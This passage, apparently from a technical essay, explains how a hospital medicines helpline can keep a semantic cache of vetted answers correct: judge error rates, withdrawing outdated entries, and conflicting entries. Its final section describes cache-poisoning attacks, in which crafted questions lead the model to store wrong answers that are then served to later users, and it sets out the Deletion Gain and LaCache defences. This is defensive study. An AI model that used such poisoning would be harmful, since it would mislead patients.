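That limit is too optimistic if most of the pairs are invalid. Suppose the judge checks 2,000 near misses on the medicines line, of which 200 are valid. It approves all 200 valid pairs and 18 (1%) of the 1,800 invalid ones. The judge is right on 99% of the pairs, but 18 of the 218 new wordings, or 8%, lead to a wrong answer. If patients use all the new wordings equally often, the added error rate is 8% of $p$, not 1%.

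The hospital could have the judge sort the near misses and a pharmacist approve the results:

| Who approves | Pairs a pharmacist reads | Time at 20 seconds each | Wrong wordings in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 0 | None | 18 |
| The judge, then a pharmacist | 218 | 73 minutes | Those the pharmacist misses |
| A pharmacist alone | 2,000 | 11 hours | Those the pharmacist misses |

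The combination takes little more than an hour and should catch most of the 18. For low-risk questions, such as those about bicycle racks, the hospital might accept the judge's approval alone, because a wrong answer would do little harm.

Krites stores a copy of the vetted answer with each new wording. If the pharmacists later change the answer, the copies stay in use until the system discards them. The medicines line should attach new wordings to entry 117 itself, so that one change or withdrawal applies to all of them.

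### Outdated answers

An answer can be correct on the day Osei approves it and wrong a month later. One way to catch this is to count how often each entry turns out right or wrong. *Many Steps into One* tested this method on AI agents that store the result of several reasoning steps and reuse it for later questions. It replayed streams of 200,000 questions while editing the facts behind the answers, and checked a random 10% of uses against the current facts.

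Two of the rules the researchers tested imitate existing agent memories, ExpeL and ACE, which in effect add a point for each success and subtract one for each failure. Across five language models, these rules served 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as the researchers' own method, even when no method received notice of the changes. When the researchers applied different withdrawal rules to the same 156 outdated memories, the two counting rules still had 50% and 47% of them in service at the end, compared with 2% for a rule that gives failures more weight.

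The counting rules fail because an old answer has already built up points. Suppose entry 117 has been right 300 times when the guideline changes for some patients, so that the answer is now wrong a quarter of the time. Every 100 uses then add 75 points and subtract 25, so the score keeps rising and the system never withdraws the entry. Even if the answer were wrong three quarters of the time, the entry would take 600 uses to lose its 300 points.

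The better rule compares how likely each result is for a healthy entry and for an outdated one. If a healthy entry fails 5% of the time and an outdated one 25%, the weights are

$$\text{failure: }\ln\frac{0.25}{0.05}\approx 1.61,\qquad \text{success: }\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75}\approx 0.24,$$

so one failure should count about as much as seven successes. The system adds 7 points for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and never lets the score fall below 0, so an entry can't build up credit. It withdraws the entry when the score reaches a limit. According to the paper, this takes 41 to 54 checked uses, depending on how rare false alarms have to be.

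The experiments used small language models and questions whose answers software could check exactly. In another test, which used real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, the counting rules kept 84% of the outdated memories in use, compared with 37% for the weighted rule. Yet overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the counting rules than with the researchers' own method. Most of the outdated memories were only slightly out of date, and using a mostly correct memory still gave better results than the model's own reasoning. Keeping outdated memories in return for higher overall accuracy may be acceptable for general knowledge, but not if the few wrong answers are about doses.

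Even the weighted rule is too slow for most of the medicines line. If patients ask a question once a week and a pharmacist checks every answer, 41 uses take over nine months. The hospital should therefore withdraw affected entries as soon as it learns of a change. The source field is mainly there to make this possible. When a new edition of the missed-dose guideline appears, the system can find every entry that cites the old edition and suspend those entries until a pharmacist has checked them.

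Withdrawal on notice works only if the notices arrive. In the study's main test, the number of outdated answers per 10,000 questions, averaged over the five models, depended on how many changes the system received notice of:

| Changes announced | Withdrawal on notice only | With the weighted rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

When every change was announced, the combined method served no outdated answers. For rare questions on the medicines line, expiry dates have to replace the weighted rule. If entries last a year and nobody notices a change in the guidance, a wrong answer stays in use for six months on average. Halving the lifetime reduces this to three months but doubles the reviews needed for 400 entries, from about eight a week to about 15. The hospital could set a lifetime of six months for medium- and high-risk entries and two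 years for directions to the car park.

The system should stop using an entry on its expiry date even if the pharmacists are behind with their reviews, because otherwise expired entries would stay in use until someone reviewed them.

### Wrong and contradictory entries

An entry can also be wrong from the start. In CataractBot's pilot, the senior surgeon approved an answer with an extra digit in the hospital's phone number, and the chatbot gave it to three people before someone corrected it. A reader can easily miss such a mistake because the rest of the sentence is correct. The medicines line could keep phone numbers, opening hours and doses in a separate list and insert them automatically, so that nobody retypes them. For medium- and high-risk entries, a second pharmacist should compare the text with its source. A wrongly recorded decision is especially harmful where precedents guide a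 model, because it can also affect decisions on similar requests.

Two entries can each look reasonable and still conflict. As CataractBot's knowledge base grew, Sachdeva and colleagues found repeated information and contradictory recommendations from different doctors. They propose a separate section for each doctor. This makes sense if surgeons follow different routines after an operation and each patient should get her own surgeon's advice. On the medicines line, separate sections would only hide a disagreement that the pharmacists should settle.

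Suppose a colleague of Osei's adds an entry for missed blood pressure tablets in general, with the advice to skip a tablet that is more than 12 hours late. A man who should have taken his ramipril at 8 a.m. writes at 10 p.m. Under entry 117 he should take it, because it is still the same day, but under the new entry he should skip it. He gets the answer from whichever entry has the higher similarity score, which depends on how he words his question.

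The system can check for such conflicts before accepting a new entry. It searches the store with the new entry's questions and compares the entry's conditions with those of any close neighbours. If one patient could meet both sets of conditions, a pharmacist reads the two answers together. A pharmacist should also review duplicates that agree, because someone may later update one and forget the other.

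### Entries planted by outsiders

Outsiders can add entries to some systems by asking questions, without any access to the storage. A semantic cache usually stores the model's answer to each new question automatically. An attacker can word a question so that the model gives a wrong answer, and the cache then sends that answer to later users who ask something similar. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a cache without a defence, 30% to 92% of the planted entries led to a wrong or malicious answer to a later question, depending on the type of attack.

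Their defence uses a weakness that these entries share. The planted question has to resemble an ordinary question, but it also needs extra content that produces the wrong answer. In the example "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?", the extra content is the year. *Deletion Gain* tests whether removing part of the stored question brings it closer to the new one:

$$DG(k,q)=\max_{s}\,\cos(s,q)-\cos(k,q)$$

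Here $k$ is the stored question, $q$ is the new one, and $s$ is any shortened version of $k$. Suppose the stored question scores 0.93 against an ordinary question about Blackwell's death, and deleting the year from the stored question raises the score to 0.98. The Deletion Gain is 0.05. For a genuine rewording, removing words usually removes meaning, so the score might fall from 0.94 to 0.90, a gain of −0.04.

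Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a positive gain. On questions with such phrases, Deletion Gain alone rejected 48% to 94% of valid matches. The *Answer Check* tests whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer. It looks for deleted words that appear in the answer but not in the new question, such as "1945" in the answer about Blackwell. A word like "briefly" would rarely appear in an answer. The check also measures whether the deletion makes the stored question less similar to the answer. The system rejects a match only if Deletion Gain and the Answer Check both flag it, which reduced false rejections on these questions to between 6% and 13%.

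With the limits set to reject 5% of valid matches, the defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries across three types of attack. At most 2.6% of planted entries still delivered their answer. The check takes a fraction of a millisecond because the system computes the embeddings of the shortened questions in advance. When the researchers designed attacks to evade the defence, up to 9% succeeded.

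The defence doesn't replace the checks for a valid match. In a replay of ordinary chat prompts with a threshold of 0.90, 84% of the matches were false. The published figures imply that the defence stopped about a third of those false matches, and only about 3% of the false matches in a similar replay of web searches. The question about methotrexate contains no suspicious addition, so deleting words from the ramipril question reveals nothing useful.

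*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer instead of the question. When a stored question matches, a language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the system compares them with the start of the stored one. If they differ too much, it discards the stored answer and completes the fresh one. In the main tests, the share of successfully planted entries that matched a later question fell from 79–95% to at most 4%. The cache still reused answers for 85–93% of honest rewordings.

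LaCache did much worse in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, where it blocked only 39% of one of the two subtler types of attack and 37% of the other. Many of those wrong answers were worded much like the right ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation. On the medicines line, a typical pair would be "take the tablet now" and "don't take the tablet now". LaCache would probably also reject some good answers there, because a pharmacist's opening words may differ from what a model would write.

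Human approval before storage changes the threat more than either defence does. On the medicines line, a patient's message can't create an entry, so an attacker would have to persuade a pharmacist to approve a false answer under her own name. She would see a stray year in a question, and she either writes the answer herself or checks the model's answer against the guideline.

Some attacks are still possible. If a judge approves new wordings automatically, outsiders can again influence which questions lead to which answers, although they can't change the answers themselves. Deletion Gain could be a useful extra check on wordings that come from patients, or the pharmacists could rewrite those wordings before storing them. A reviewer might also overlook a small change made by an attacker, as the surgeon overlooked the extra digit.

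A stolen staff account is more serious, because the false entry would carry a real pharmacist's name and might stay in use until its expiry date. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the storage, so their results don't apply to this case. The hospital can reduce the danger by requiring two people with separate accounts to approve every medium- and high-risk entry, and by notifying pharmacists whenever an entry appears under their name.
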